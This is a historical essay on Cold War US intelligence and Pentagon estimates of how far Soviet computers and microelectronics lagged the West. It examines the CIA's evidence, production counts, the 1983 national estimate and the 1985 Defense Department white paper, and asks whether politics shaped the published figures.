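A single board or chip may not represent a whole industry. The ES-1040 board was East German, and the CIA rated East German work much higher than Soviet work, partly because East Germany had easier access to Western technology. Anyone who judged Soviet computers by that board would have underestimated the lag.

Models from other bloc countries also varied. Poland's ES-1032 fitted its processor, memory and input-output channels into one cabinet. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* rates it well above comparable Soviet models and attributes the difference to better components, since all the computers shared an architecture.

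Analysts also had to establish where a machine's parts were made, because imported parts were no evidence of what domestic factories could produce. The ES-1055's memory chips each stored 1,024 bits. The CIA thought East Germany could make such chips, but did not know whether these were East German or Western.

The CIA left disk drives and printers out of the 1980 study because it had too little information about them. It also removed passages before releasing the study in 2007, and the public version does not give the number of boards and chips the analysts examined. A few Western evaluations were public at the time. Koenig (1976) presented one of them, *An evaluation of the East German RYAD 1040 system*, at an American computer conference.

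Hobbyists have since opened Soviet chips and published photographs of them. Shirriff (2020), in *Looking inside a vintage Soviet TTL logic integrated circuit*, examined a simple chip made in 1984, of a type used in a clock from a Soyuz spacecraft. It had unused transistors and a lot of wasted space, though not necessarily because the factory was backward. Shirriff thought the manufacturer might have used one layout for several products, and that American firms were under more pressure to save space and cut costs.

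Shirriff also puts the Soviet lag in chips at about nine years, but he took this figure from two CIA reports, not from examining the chip. It therefore doesn't independently confirm the CIA's estimates.

### Original designs and weak factories

Microprocessors let analysts judge Soviet design skill separately from manufacturing skill. In 1978 an American firm received a Soviet K587 microprocessor. According to the CIA's 1985 paper, the firm's evaluations showed that the Soviets could design such chips themselves. Even when they followed an American chip, they adapted the design to their own production methods rather than copying it exactly.

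The K580 was the Soviet counterpart of Intel's 8080A. Zeptobars' *KR580IK80A* (2012), a photographic study of one version, found that it could run the same code as the Intel chip but had different wiring. Its thinnest lines were six micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. To estimate a lag from that width, an analyst would need to know when Soviet and American factories each first made chips with such lines.

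CIA director William Casey wrote in *Technology for Peace*, a 1984 article for *Leaders* magazine, that all Soviet monolithic chips were copies of American designs. Less than a year later, the agency's paper contradicted this, citing the 1978 evaluations of the K587.

If Soviet designers were capable of original work, the lag more likely came from their factories. The analysts found evidence for this in the kinds of microprocessor the Soviets made. About a dozen of the 20 types they had identified were bit-slice chips, each of which handles only a few bits of a number, so a computer designer has to join several to make a full processor. A single-chip processor is cheaper, smaller and more reliable, but harder to manufacture.

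American firms also sold bit-slice chips, so making them was not in itself a sign of weakness. The Soviet K1804, for example, copied AMD's 2901. But the Soviets also made bit-slice chips in metal-oxide semiconductor (MOS) technology, which allows many components to fit on one chip. Western and Japanese firms did not do this because it was inefficient and wasted money. The Soviets most likely did it because their factories had trouble making a whole processor on one chip.

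This evidence shows where the Soviets lagged, but not by how many years. By 1984 they had single-chip 16-bit processors, though only in low-volume production. The 16-bit processors they made in quantity still consisted of several chips.

### The time it takes to copy a chip

To copy a chip from a sample, engineers open the package, photograph the circuit and remove it layer by layer to see how the parts connect. In *Was there Cyrillic text visible on Intel 386 chips after decapping?* (2019), Frank Dittmann of the Deutsches Museum describes how an East German laboratory in Erfurt did this to a DEC microprocessor in the mid-1980s and found a message that the American designers had hidden in the metal wiring, in broken Russian: "When are you going to stop stealing".

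Some designers also set traps. According to *The Story of the Soviet Z80 Processor*, an article on the microprocessor history website CPU Shack, the American firm Zilog included circuits in its Z80 that worked differently from how they looked. One circuit seemed to have three inputs but worked as if it had two. At first, Soviet engineers could find such traps only by probing the circuits inside the chip.

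The CIA estimated in 1985 that a Soviet team would need one to four years to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor. If the engineers could not start until the original was on sale, their copy would be at least that far behind, however good their factories were. The full lag also included the time needed to choose and obtain the chip and to start production.

The minimum does not apply if the copier steals the design before the chip goes on sale, or if it designs its own chip, as the Soviets did with the K587.

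Engineers in Kiev began copying Intel's 8080 as the K580 in August 1976, two years after the 8080's release, and completed the first prototypes in 1977–78, according to CPU Shack (2021). The copying took about one to two years, at the quicker end of the range the CIA estimated. The CIA's date for the K580, 1978, may therefore refer to a prototype rather than a chip in steady production.

Starting production could take longer than copying the design. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes an early case, the Texas Instruments SN51 series, which went into mass production in 1962. Alexander Shokin, the head of Soviet microelectronics, gave his engineers three months to copy one of the chips. Copying the circuit pattern was easy, but the team of 250 also had to learn more than 300 manufacturing operations. They didn't set up pilot production until 1965, a lag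 of about three years, and full production began only in 1969, a lag of about seven.

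## Counting how many computers and chips the Soviets made and used

A country can be five years behind in the best chip it makes and much further behind in what its factories and offices have. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), an economic study of 25 major technologies in 139 countries, treats these as separate gaps. The curve of a technology's use over time has roughly the same shape in every country, but it may be further to the right because the technology arrived later, or lower because people use it less. First delivery dates measure only the delay in arrival, so the CIA had to count computers and chips to find out how many Soviet industry made and used.

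### How the analysts counted

The CIA explained how it counted Ryad mainframes in an appendix to its 1977 study. Americans who visited the Minsk computer plant in 1974 estimated that it was making 400 to 500 computers a year, with twice as many ES-1020s as Minsk-32s, an older model. From this, the CIA estimated that the plant made 300 ES-1020s and 150 Minsk-32s. For 1975 it assumed that the plant's capacity had not changed, and it knew that the Minsk-32 was being phased out. The analysts had high confidence in their figures up to 1974 but less in those for 1975, the year of highest output.

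By this count, Soviet production rose from 10 Ryads in 1971 to 700 in 1975, for a total of 1,370 over the five years. The whole bloc made about 1,700, which the CIA estimated was only 10–15% of what the planners had expected. The Soviets had never published a target, and the percentage seems to be based on a hint in 1971 from a senior planning official that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads would be available by 1975.

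Soviet sources could disagree widely about output. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) gives several figures for personal computers. The main Soviet model was the Agat, a copy of the Apple II. A vice president of the Academy of Sciences wrote that the country made only "dozens" of personal computers a year, while another academy scientist wrote that schools alone would get more than 1,300 Agats in 1985. The CIA itself expected total deliveries of a few thousand. IBM had sold 1.5 million personal computers in 1984, so even the highest of these figures was well under 1% of IBM's sales.

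Differences in how Soviet and Western sources used terms also made production figures hard to compare. Wellman (1989), in *A Chip in the Curtain*, cites computer specialist Carl Hammer's warning that "mass production" meant making about a million personal computers a year at IBM but closer to 5,000 computers in the Soviet Union. Soviet factories made 14,000 industrial robots in 1984, according to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987), but most were simple machines that Western engineers would have called manipulators.

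### Chips, minicomputers and supercomputers

In March 1985 the CIA cited an American market research firm's estimate that companies outside the communist world had shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA's analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, or between 60,000 and 600,000 chips. The range was wide because, as they admitted, their information was fragmentary.

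In autumn 1981, the Soviets were forecast to make 1,500 SM-4 minicomputers that year. By the end of 1981, DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed worldwide. These had built up over about a decade, so DEC must have averaged roughly 10,000 machines a year, about seven times the SM-4 forecast. That is a large gap, because the SM series was the main minicomputer line for the entire Soviet Union, while DEC was only one American manufacturer.

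Wellman similarly compares the 38.4 million computers operating in the United States at the end of 1987 with Soviet plans to make tens of thousands a year, and concludes that the two countries' production differed by three orders of magnitude. It would be fairer to compare the American total with the Soviet plan to have 1.1 million microcomputers installed by 1990. The United States already had about 35 times that many computers three years earlier.

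The figures for the largest computers are the most misleading, even though both are yearly averages. The CIA estimated that the Soviets had built between five and ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979, while Cray Research had delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year since 1976. The Elbrus-1 was far less powerful than the Cray-1, so these similar rates don't show that the Soviets had kept up. Even at the advertised speed, ten single-processor Elbrus-1s together would have performed 15 million operations per second, less than a sixth of what the Soviets planned for one Elbrus-2. The CIA's estimate was also rough, because the analysts based it on remarks by Soviet scientists and on the physical size of the machine.

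### Turning a shortage into years

In 1985 the CIA added about four years to its estimate of the Soviet lag in mainframes to account for quantity, quality and value for money. It gave no formula and did not say how much each factor contributed, so the four years are best read as the analysts' judgment. For minicomputers and memory chips, it said only that "several" more years could be added.

The CIA believed that the Soviets were making enough computers of the second Ryad family for at least their priority users. A favoured military institute might therefore have been seven or eight years behind in mainframes, while a typical factory was 11 or 12 years behind.

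A shortage of computers can be expressed in years by finding when the leading country had as many as the other has now. According to the CIA memorandum of July 1971, the Soviets made about 5,200 computers from 1955 to 1969 and another 800 in 1970, a total of about 6,000. The United States made about 90,000 from 1955 to 1969 and 16,000 in 1970. If total production is used to estimate the number of computers installed, the lag in 1970 was the time since the American total had passed 6,000.

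If American factories never made more than 16,000 computers a year before 1970, they made at most 80,000 from 1965 to 1969. At least 10,000 of the 90,000 must therefore have existed by the end of 1964, so the lag was at least six years.

Assuming that American output grew at a steady rate gives a longer estimate. A rate of about 16% a year fits both the total of 90,000 and the output of 16,000 in 1970. The American total would then have passed 6,000 in late 1957, a lag of 13 years. American output probably grew faster than this at first, because it started from almost nothing, so the total would have passed 6,000 later and the lag would be shorter. The lag was therefore between six and 13 years.

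Neither figure accounts for scrapped or exported computers. The Soviet Union had more people than the United States, so its lag in computers per person was longer.

The lag was even longer when measured by the time Soviet factories would need to reach the American output of 1970. The CIA estimated that the value of Soviet computer output had been growing by about 21% a year. If the number of computers grew as fast, catching up to that level would take about 16 years.

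A shortage can be expressed as a lag in years, but the length of the lag depends heavily on how fast the leader's output was growing. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), a report on a conference of outside experts, gives expected sales growth of 2% a year for mainframes, 8–9% for minicomputers and 20% for personal computers. At those rates, a country that sells half as many of each as the leader is 35 years behind in mainframes, eight or nine in minicomputers and less than four in personal computers. If the leader's sales have stopped growing, a shortage can't be converted into years this way.

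Converting a shortage into years of lag makes even an extreme shortage look modest when the product is new. Microprocessors had existed only since 1971, so no shortage in 1983 could have amounted to a lag of more than 12 years. If Western shipments had doubled every year, Soviet output 100 to 1,000 times lower would have meant a lag of seven to ten years. This is a few years more than the four to six years that the CIA got from dates, and roughly consistent with its "several". A different doubling time would give a different lag.

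There is no obvious way to convert differences in quality into years of lag, because an unreliable new computer is not equivalent to a reliable old one. The CIA reported that Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers to do a job for which the American Minuteman and MX missiles used one. The Soviets needed the extra two because their computers were unreliable. Individual computers had failed in Soviet test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of them.

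### How large production runs raise yields

A shortage of chips could also delay the next generation of chips. Suppose one manufacturing step spoils one chip in a thousand. A factory that makes 2,000 chips will find about two with that fault, and its engineers may put them down to chance. A factory that makes two million will find about 2,000, enough for its engineers to see a pattern and trace it to the faulty step. Once they correct it, the yield rises and each good chip costs less. The factory can then sell more chips, and the larger runs expose rarer faults.

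The CIA thought that low production might hold back Soviet chipmaking in this way, based on American manufacturers' explanations of their own high yields. But those companies also had better equipment, so their success does not show how much production volume alone contributed.

In its 1987 study, the CIA cited an estimate that the Soviet chip industry could produce more than ten times as much in its existing buildings with American processes and equipment. If so, the Soviets had plenty of factory space but used it poorly. A tenfold increase would still not have closed the gap in microprocessors, but the estimate covered chips in general, and that gap may have been smaller.

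According to the same study, the Soviets needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and begin pilot production. The United States also stayed at least three to four years ahead in serial production because the Soviets were weak at volume production.

The military lag could be shorter. Analysts said in 1987 that the Soviets often put new chips into weapons while factories were still making prototypes, whereas the Americans usually waited for full-scale production. In 1985 the CIA had known of no specific weapon that used a Soviet microprocessor, but the 1987 claim covered all chips, not just microprocessors, and the analysts may have had new information.

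### Computers in factories, offices and schools

The experts at the 1986 conference, whose views the CIA published the following year, generally put Soviet information technology five to ten years or more behind the West. They thought the Soviets were even further behind in using it, but did not estimate by how much.

Counts of computers do not measure how much they were used. The CIA reported in 1971 that new Soviet computers often went unused for months because nobody could program them. In 1977 the CIA wrote that Soviet organisations ran their computers for 11 to 12 hours a day, while Western users considered at least 16 to 18 hours necessary to justify the cost. A Soviet computer also needed two and a half to three times as many staff as a Western one.

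The Soviet lag in using computers was probably longer in business than in science. Of the 1,220 Soviet installations the CIA had located by the end of 1970, about half were in scientific research organisations and only a quarter in production organisations. The analysts thought at least 60% of the computers did scientific work. In 1977 they expected that the country would have about 5,000 Ryad computers by 1980, but that fewer than 5% of its roughly 50,000 industrial enterprises would have one.

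Soviet enterprises were slow to adopt computers in the 1980s. In a paper on the subject, the CIA found that after two decades of effort, fewer than 10% of enterprises had automated management systems, most of which handled only accounts. Wellman gives a similar figure of 7.5% for centrally controlled state enterprises.

In 1985 the CIA found evidence for two explanations of this, that enterprises could not get computers and that they did not want them. A Soviet newspaper reported that the industry was meeting only 5% of the country's need for small computers, yet the CIA also found little demand from plant managers. These findings are compatible if "need" meant what planners thought the economy should have, rather than what managers were asking for.

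Managers had good reasons to hesitate to install computer systems, since their rewards depended mainly on meeting production targets and installation could interrupt production. Wellman adds that many managers hoarded supplies and doctored their reports, which accurate computer records would have made harder. The CIA described a machine-tool plant in Ivanovo that modernised on its own initiative, without full approval from its ministry. It became the most advanced plant of its kind in the country, but lost two million rubles in incentive funds and half its staff.

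Even successful innovations rarely spread. A Soviet official said that the economy used about 24,000 of the inventions submitted each year, and that 90% of the inventions that industry adopted went to only one or two enterprises. Customers could also receive more equipment than they could use. One industrial concern received three times as many robots as it had requested, because its ministry was under pressure to modernise.

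In 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a plan to put as many as ten million personal computers in schools over the following decade. The CIA calculated that about 265 schools, less than 1% of the country's secondary schools, would have their own computers that year, and that about 200 of them would use foreign machines. All secondary schools had to teach the new computer course, so those without computers were to offer a theory-only version.

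## The national estimate and the Pentagon's public reports

The CIA's studies of delivery dates, hardware and production dealt mainly with computers and chips. In 1983, NIE 11-12-83, a secret joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, compared Soviet and Western military technology in a wider range of fields, from explosives to lasers. About two years later, the Defense Department included similar figures for microelectronics in a public report.

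### The lags in the 1983 estimate

In the estimate, which the National Intelligence Council circulated, the agencies put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall. They meant technology that was ready for weapons designers to use, whether or not any weapon contained it yet. The agencies thought the Soviets led the world in chemical warfare and in some research on directed energy (lasers and other beam weapons), but were as much as 15 years behind in parts of computing. They did not explain how they combined these differences into the five-year figure.

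The agencies wrote that the Soviets had "probably" been 10 to 12 years behind in microelectronics in the mid-1970s and were now "perhaps only three to five" years behind. They estimated that the lag in computing was five to 15 years, and longest in software, at 10 years, and peripherals (the disk drives, printers and other equipment attached to a computer), at 15. The estimate for peripherals falls between the CIA's later figures of about 10 years for high-performance disks and 18 for magnetic tape.

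The agencies also thought that the Soviets might be falling further behind in computing. A single secret document therefore contained both this view and the view that Soviet chips were catching up, two years before the public statements of 1985.

### The table of relative standings

The agencies summarised their judgments in a table with a row for each field of technology and a scale running from "US ahead" through "equal" to "USSR ahead". A circle marked the relative position in research and early development, and a cross marked it in technology that was ready to use. The agencies added an arrow where they thought they could tell which way the position was moving.

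The agencies gave some of their reasons in short comments. They expected American progress in very fast and very dense chips to sustain the US lead in microelectronics. They thought weak Soviet microprocessors were limiting the development of computer-controlled machine tools. They also noted that the Soviet military might partly offset some of its limitations by using analog, hybrid or optical devices instead of purely digital ones.

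The table did not give lags in years, and the evidence behind it was mixed. According to its notes, each mark combined many separate judgments, "some of which have been objectively analyzed and others inferred". The agencies did not indicate which were which. An analyst who had never seen the computer inside a Soviet radar might, for example, infer the computer's quality from how well the radar tracked aircraft. Such an inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a delivery date or a dissected chip.

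The agencies consulted American experts about the state of the art in both countries in microelectronics, computing, lasers, and guidance and navigation. They relied on their own analysts in the remaining fields. Outside help was useful because estimating a lag requires knowing when each country reached the same level, and a specialist in Soviet industry might not know what American laboratories had just achieved. This help probably made the judgments on chips and computers more reliable than most of the others. But the experts would have depended on the agencies for information about secret Soviet work, and could not have checked it independently.

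The agencies admitted to an "incomplete understanding" of where the two countries stood and how fast their technologies were changing, yet their estimate put the current lag in microelectronics within a range of only two years.

### Why a technology lag is not a weapons lag

According to the estimate, the Soviets had moved computer technology into deployed military systems six years faster, on average, than the United States. This would have offset part of the American lead. A technology the Soviets acquired 10 years after the Americans would reach Soviet forces only four years after it reached American ones. With a lag of 15 years, it would arrive nine years later, and with a lag of five years, it would arrive a year earlier.

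Soviet weapons development was cautious. Once the leadership had approved a new weapon, its designers largely froze the technology. A weapon with several advanced subsystems then took nine to 12 years to enter service, so its electronics were old by the time it arrived.

The Soviets made up for this by modernising their weapons often. The agencies estimated that a modernised weapon with one or a few new major subsystems, such as a missile's guidance system, generally took five years or more. Smaller upgrades to weapons already in production or in the field took less than five. In each area, the Soviets fielded a new or modernised weapon every five to ten years on average.

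A hypothetical example shows how this could produce a six-year advantage. Suppose new electronics can enter a weapon only when it is modernised. If one country modernises its weapons every six years, a new technology waits three years on average for the next opportunity. If the other does so every 18 years, the average wait is nine years. The first country then gets new technology into its weapons six years sooner on average, even if both countries' engineers take equally long to do the work.

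The evidence for the real figure is unclear, because the agencies listed no weapons or dates to support it. To calculate such an average, they would have needed to know when each technology became available and when it entered service. But in March 1985 the CIA still had no information that any specific weapon used a Soviet microprocessor. The six-year figure may have been based on older types of computer, such as those the CIA had identified in Soviet missiles, in which case it might not have applied to the chips of the 1980s.

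The agencies were also inconsistent about the lag in microelectronics. They gave three to five years as the lag in the technology itself in one passage, and as the lag in introducing advanced microelectronics into military systems in another. These could both be true only if the two countries took equally long to get a new chip into a weapon. But the agencies believed that the Soviets were much faster at getting new computers into weapons, and they did not explain why chips would be different.

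Even an accurate figure for the lag in deployed electronics would not have shown how good the weapons were. According to the notes to the table, a lag in a technology did not make the weapons using it inadequate for their missions. For example, the CIA knew of no test failure caused by the unreliable computers on Soviet missiles. The agencies also believed that Soviet engineers had sometimes used less advanced technology to build weapons that, given their large production runs, were at least as effective as modern Western ones. The CIA believed that high-priority military projects had enough computers.

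The lag mattered more for tasks that depended heavily on computing. The agencies expected it to hamper missile defence, anti-submarine warfare, and command and control. They also thought that Soviet weakness in signal processing, which extracts useful information from sensor data, would make it hard to defend against American stealth aircraft.

The Soviets sometimes had the technology for a weapon but struggled to manufacture it. The agencies reported that problems were disrupting production of the T-72 tank, the MiG-31 aircraft and the Typhoon submarine. They concluded that Soviet research organisations had probably become better at developing advanced weapons than Soviet industry was at making them.

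### From the secret estimate to a public figure

The Director of Central Intelligence wanted to know whether the agencies could release the estimate in unclassified form. In April 1984 an official at the National Intelligence Council sent contributors a copy of the summary volume, with brackets around the statements that seemed most to need rewording or removal.

The official left the figures for microelectronics unbracketed. He or she bracketed the next sentence, which put the Soviets as much as 15 years behind in parts of computing, and a later statement that they might be falling further behind. If the agencies had deleted everything in brackets, readers would have seen all the evidence that the Soviets were catching up in chips but less of the evidence about computers.

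The slant was probably not deliberate. The official also bracketed several Soviet strengths, including the lead in chemical warfare, and left a reference to the five-to-15-year computer lag in the opening summary. The official seems to have used the brackets to protect secrets, but removing secrets can still slant a document.

The U.S. Department of Defense's white paper of September 1985 covered a narrower subject, the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. Some of its wording is close to that of the 1983 estimate. For example, both state that the Soviets had narrowed the lead in nearly all key technologies or technological areas, and both give chemical warfare as a field in which the Soviets led the world. The white paper probably drew on the estimate or on the same material.

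They gave the same lag of 10 to 12 years for the mid-1970s, but put the present lag at four to six years instead of three to five. They also dropped the words "probably" and "perhaps". The table below subtracts each lag from the year it describes, using 1975 for the mid-1970s, to show which year's Western technology the Soviets would have matched.

| Source of the estimate | Year described | Soviet lag in microelectronics | Western technology matched |
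|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | 1975 | 10–12 years | 1963–65 |
| National Intelligence Council | 1983 | 3–5 years | 1978–80 |
| U.S. Department of Defense | 1985 | 4–6 years | 1979–81 |

At the midpoints of these ranges, Soviet chipmaking advanced by 15 years' worth of Western progress between 1975 and 1983, and by only one year's worth between 1983 and 1985. Taken literally, this means the lag had begun to grow again before the white paper came out. But the ranges overlap, so the change more likely reflects a revised estimate than a measured reversal.

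### Was the lag really 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s?

The white paper's figure for 1985 is close to the lags the CIA estimated for memory chips and microprocessors. But the CIA's dates for individual chips do not support the claim that the lag had halved since the mid-1970s.

Older Soviet chips were not much further behind than newer ones, though they should have been if the lag had fallen that far. A series copied from Texas Instruments reached full production in 1969, about seven years late. The CIA put the lag at five years for the copy of Intel's 8080A, which it dated to 1978, and at four to seven years for the three Intel copies it dated to 1983.

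These few cases are not a fair sample of Soviet chips, and their dates do not all record the same event. Still, they suggest a lag of roughly four to seven years throughout the period. The higher figure for the mid-1970s could be correct if the agencies were using a stricter standard, such as volume production or the general level of Soviet factories, but the later figure would then need to be based on the same standard. If the agencies measured ordinary production in 1975 and the best new chips in 1983, some of the narrowing came from the change in standard.

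### The 2,500 pieces of equipment

The U.S. Department of Defense credited the narrowing largely to imported machinery. It reported that between the early 1970s and the early 1980s the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for every stage of chipmaking, from preparing materials to testing the finished product. The total included equipment that was not under export control.

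The paper itemised some of the illegal purchases from two consecutive years in the early 1970s:

| Equipment | Use | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal pullers | Growing silicon crystals | 30 | 24 |
| Diffusion furnaces | Spreading other substances into the silicon | 99 | 64 |
| Mask aligners | Lining up the circuit pattern on a wafer | 10 | – |
| Photorepeaters and pattern generators | Making masks | – | 6 |
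| Epitaxial reactors | Growing thin layers on a wafer | – | 3 |
| Chip testers | Finding faulty chips | 3 | 1 |

Of these 240 machines, 217 were crystal pullers and furnaces, and only 16 were for making or aligning masks. A factory needs accurate, well-aligned masks to form small features, so those 16 machines may have done more to raise the technical level of Soviet chips than all the furnaces, which would mainly have let factories make more chips. In a total of 2,500 pieces, a furnace counts the same as a pattern generator, and a machine bought in 1972 counts the same as one bought in 1982, although the older one would have been out of date by the time of the white paper.

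The total also does not show how much the Soviets produced with the equipment. The Japanese-built plant in Yerevan, for example, had fallen far short of its rated output. According to the Defense Department, the Soviets had recently come close to finishing a set of buildings for making military chips and had acquired the machinery to equip many of them. Some of that machinery may therefore have contributed little to the chips available in 1985.

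The department did not explain how it had separated the effect of imported equipment from that of Soviet research, Soviet-built machinery or experience. Its reasoning may also have been circular. An analyst might reasonably infer that a factory with Western machines from 1979 could make chips to the Western standard of that year. But if the estimated lag rested on that inference, its fall could not also be evidence that the machines had worked.

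The white paper estimated that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe imported up to 100 million finished Western chips a year. Analysts therefore could not assume that the electronics in a new Soviet computer or weapon showed what Soviet factories could make.

For military research more generally, the department had the Soviets' own assessments of what they had gained from the West. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons production, collected requests for Western documents and equipment from 12 industries and reported the results each year. According to these reports, Western technology benefited more than 4,000 military research projects a year in the late 1970s and more than 5,000 in the early 1980s. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years in developing a radar for their own aircraft.

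The Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, though it still considered the totals conservative. The savings also cannot simply be subtracted from a lag, because the Soviets seem to have used at least part of the time they saved to attempt more difficult projects. The white paper reported that they were fielding more sophisticated weapons but that the time they needed to do so had stayed about the same.

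The paper also explained why the method might soon stop working. To copy a newer chip, engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together, and master its complex manufacturing steps. They would need better Western equipment and more time for each chip, which is why the department warned that the gap might widen.

### Soviet Military Power, 1981–1990

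The Pentagon's illustrated annual report, *Soviet Military Power*, gave the public a much broader picture of Soviet forces. The 1990 edition lists nine editions, published between September 1981 and September 1990. The first grew out of briefings for NATO defence ministers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's December 1981 article, also titled *Soviet Military Power*, reports that officials spent months declassifying intelligence for that edition and released it in the United States and overseas at the same time.

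These reports were mostly about missiles, submarines and tanks, and the early editions tended to treat electronics as one of the ways Western technology was helping the Soviet military. In the preface to *Soviet Military Power* (1984), defense secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that Soviet science and the exploitation of Western technology had "sharply eroded the qualitative edge" that the West had relied on to offset larger Soviet forces, but he did not say by how many years.

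The next edition, *Soviet Military Power* (1985), reported that the Soviets were introducing computers and automation into arms production, a goal they had first set in the 1960s. It said they were using Western production techniques, acquired legally and illegally, to make their factories more efficient. This was more favourable than the CIA's account of how slowly computers were spreading through Soviet industry as a whole. Both accounts could be right if arms factories had priority for the equipment, but the Pentagon gave no count of automated plants.

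In 1986 the Pentagon was more specific about Soviet weaknesses. It told the public that Soviet engineers understood computer technology well but had trouble turning it into products, that manufacturing problems made their chips unreliable, and that their software had fundamental problems. It also said that military designers got new electronics faster under Soviet central planning than under the American system. The 1983 estimate had made a similar claim that included a figure of six years, which the Pentagon did not repeat.

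By March 1987 the Pentagon was telling the public that the Soviets were an average of 10 years behind in civil and industrial uses of computing, but that the Western lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to "4 to 6 years today". The microelectronics estimate repeated the September 1985 white paper almost word for word. This suggests that officials had reused the old text rather than measured the lag again, although the lag could have stayed the same for those 18 months.

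In April 1988 the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reported on a new Pentagon study. According to the study, however, the United States had a sizable advantage in microelectronics and high-speed data processing. The following month, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* reported that the Soviets had caught up or were closing in on the United States in many military technologies but remained well behind in computers, which it called vital to all the others.

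### The Pentagon's list of 20 technologies

The Pentagon also compared the two countries each year in the 20 basic technologies it considered most important militarily. Like the intelligence agencies in 1983, it sorted the technologies by whether the United States was ahead, the two were equal or the Soviet Union was ahead, and used arrows to show where the balance was changing. The figure reported in 1985, that the Soviets were catching up in six of the 20, was a count of technologies classified this way.

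Such a count is easy to misread because an arrow does not show how long the lag was or how fast it was shrinking. The Soviets could have been catching up in six technologies while remaining behind in all of them, and the count would be the same whether they had gained six months or six years. The count also gives every technology equal weight. The intelligence agencies had cautioned against this in the notes to their own table, because microelectronics would affect far more future weapons than most other fields.

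The total also depends on how officials divide the technologies. If they list computers and software separately, a Soviet weakness in computing counts twice. The list was more useful for showing Congress where the balance was shifting than for measuring the size of the American lead.

### How the lag could be both narrowing and widening in 1985

In November 1985, two months after the white paper, Gannes (1985) wrote in a Fortune article, *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, that the Soviet Union was in danger of falling further behind in microelectronics. The Defense Department thought the Soviets had gained most in this field. But Gannes's warning, like the white paper's, was about the future, and he accepted that the Soviets had done impressively well in closing the technology gap since 1945.

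Whether the chip lag appeared to have narrowed or widened by 1985 depended on the starting year. The lag estimated for 1985 was about six years shorter than the 10 to 12 years estimated for the mid-1970s, but about a year longer than the three to five years estimated for 1983.

The estimated lag also depended on whether the analyst was considering chips or whole computers. The CIA's estimate of the lag in magnetic tape units grew from about 10 years in 1977 to 18 in 1984, while Soviet chips were supposedly catching up. A computer that depends on large amounts of stored data is of limited use without good tapes and disks, however fast its processor. Analysts could therefore report a narrowing lag if they judged progress by the best Soviet components, or a widening one if they judged it by complete, working systems.

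The third difference was between equipment acquired and products delivered. A machine that reached a Soviet factory in 1980 would immediately add to the count of Western equipment. It would affect the CIA's delivery dates only once the factory had installed it, learned to use it and sold a product made with it. Equipment counts could therefore show progress years before delivery dates did, but they could also suggest progress that never came if machines sat idle or produced mostly faulty chips.

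Foreign equipment could also bring a factory up to the level of the machines it had bought without helping it develop the next generation. The Soviets might narrow the lag while installing Western machinery, then fall behind again as Western firms replaced their own. This is the most convincing way to reconcile the two claims, because it explains how the same imports could produce a past gain and a future loss. But it assumes that the earlier gain was real, which the CIA's dates for individual chips support only weakly.

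Analysts could have tested the assumption by following one series of products, such as successive generations of DRAM, and comparing when each entered serial production in the West and in the Soviet Union. A shrinking interval would have been good evidence that the gap was narrowing. The white paper instead compared two overall judgments, without naming the chips behind either.

### Did the figures serve budgets and export policy?

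The Pentagon had clear reasons to emphasise Soviet progress. It was asking Congress for more money, and Weinberger wrote in the 1984 edition of *Soviet Military Power* that a full appreciation of the threat "provides the basis and the rationale for our defense program". The first edition had appeared in September 1981, just before President Reagan announced his plans for the MX missile and the B-1 bomber. The United States also wanted allied governments to support higher defence spending and stricter export controls, and releasing the report overseas put the case to their citizens.

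In the white paper, the U.S. Department of Defense argued that protecting dual-use products was just as important as protecting the know-how behind them, contrary to the Bucy panel's 1976 advice to concentrate on know-how. A finding that 2,500 pieces of equipment had greatly reduced the Western lead was a strong argument for controlling exports of machines. In 1987 the Pentagon told the public that the West's technological lead would continue to shrink unless Western countries maintained strong safeguards.

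The selection of figures also favoured the Pentagon's case. The 1983 estimate showed the gap narrowing most dramatically in microelectronics. The white paper's discussion of computers and microelectronics featured that result but left out the estimated lags of 10 years in software and 15 in peripherals. The paper also dropped "probably" and "perhaps", which made two uncertain judgments look like a measurement.

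There is good evidence, however, that the Pentagon did not invent the figures for the public. The intelligence agencies had already given the lag of 10 to 12 years in a secret document. They put the current lag at three to five years, but the Pentagon published four to six, even though the shorter range would have alarmed readers more. The longer range matched what CIA analysts had found for microprocessors in March 1985.

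The Pentagon also published evidence that weakened its case. Besides the white paper's warning about newer chips, the Pentagon had reported publicly by 1987 that Soviet chips were unreliable, Soviet software was poor and Soviet civil computing lagged by 10 years.

The Pentagon's policies also did not depend on a narrowing lag. By 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported, the Pentagon had adopted "competitive strategies", which set American strengths against lasting Soviet weaknesses. Microelectronics was one of those strengths, so a large American lead was now a reason to invest in weapons that exploited it. Supporters of export controls could likewise argue that the controls needed to be stricter if the lag was shrinking, or that they were working if it was not. In the white paper, the Defense Department also made the second argument. The Soviets filled only about a third of their requests for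 Western technology each year, which the department considered a strong sign that Western controls and security measures had some effect.

There is therefore a stronger case that politics influenced the selection and wording of the figures than that it influenced the figures themselves. The secret estimate, the CIA's paper and the white paper gave similar lags for chips in the early 1980s, but they were not independent measurements. The CIA contributed to national estimates and may have helped to prepare the white paper, so an error in the agency's evidence could have appeared in all three even if no one in the Pentagon exaggerated.

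## Reviews written to decide what to embargo

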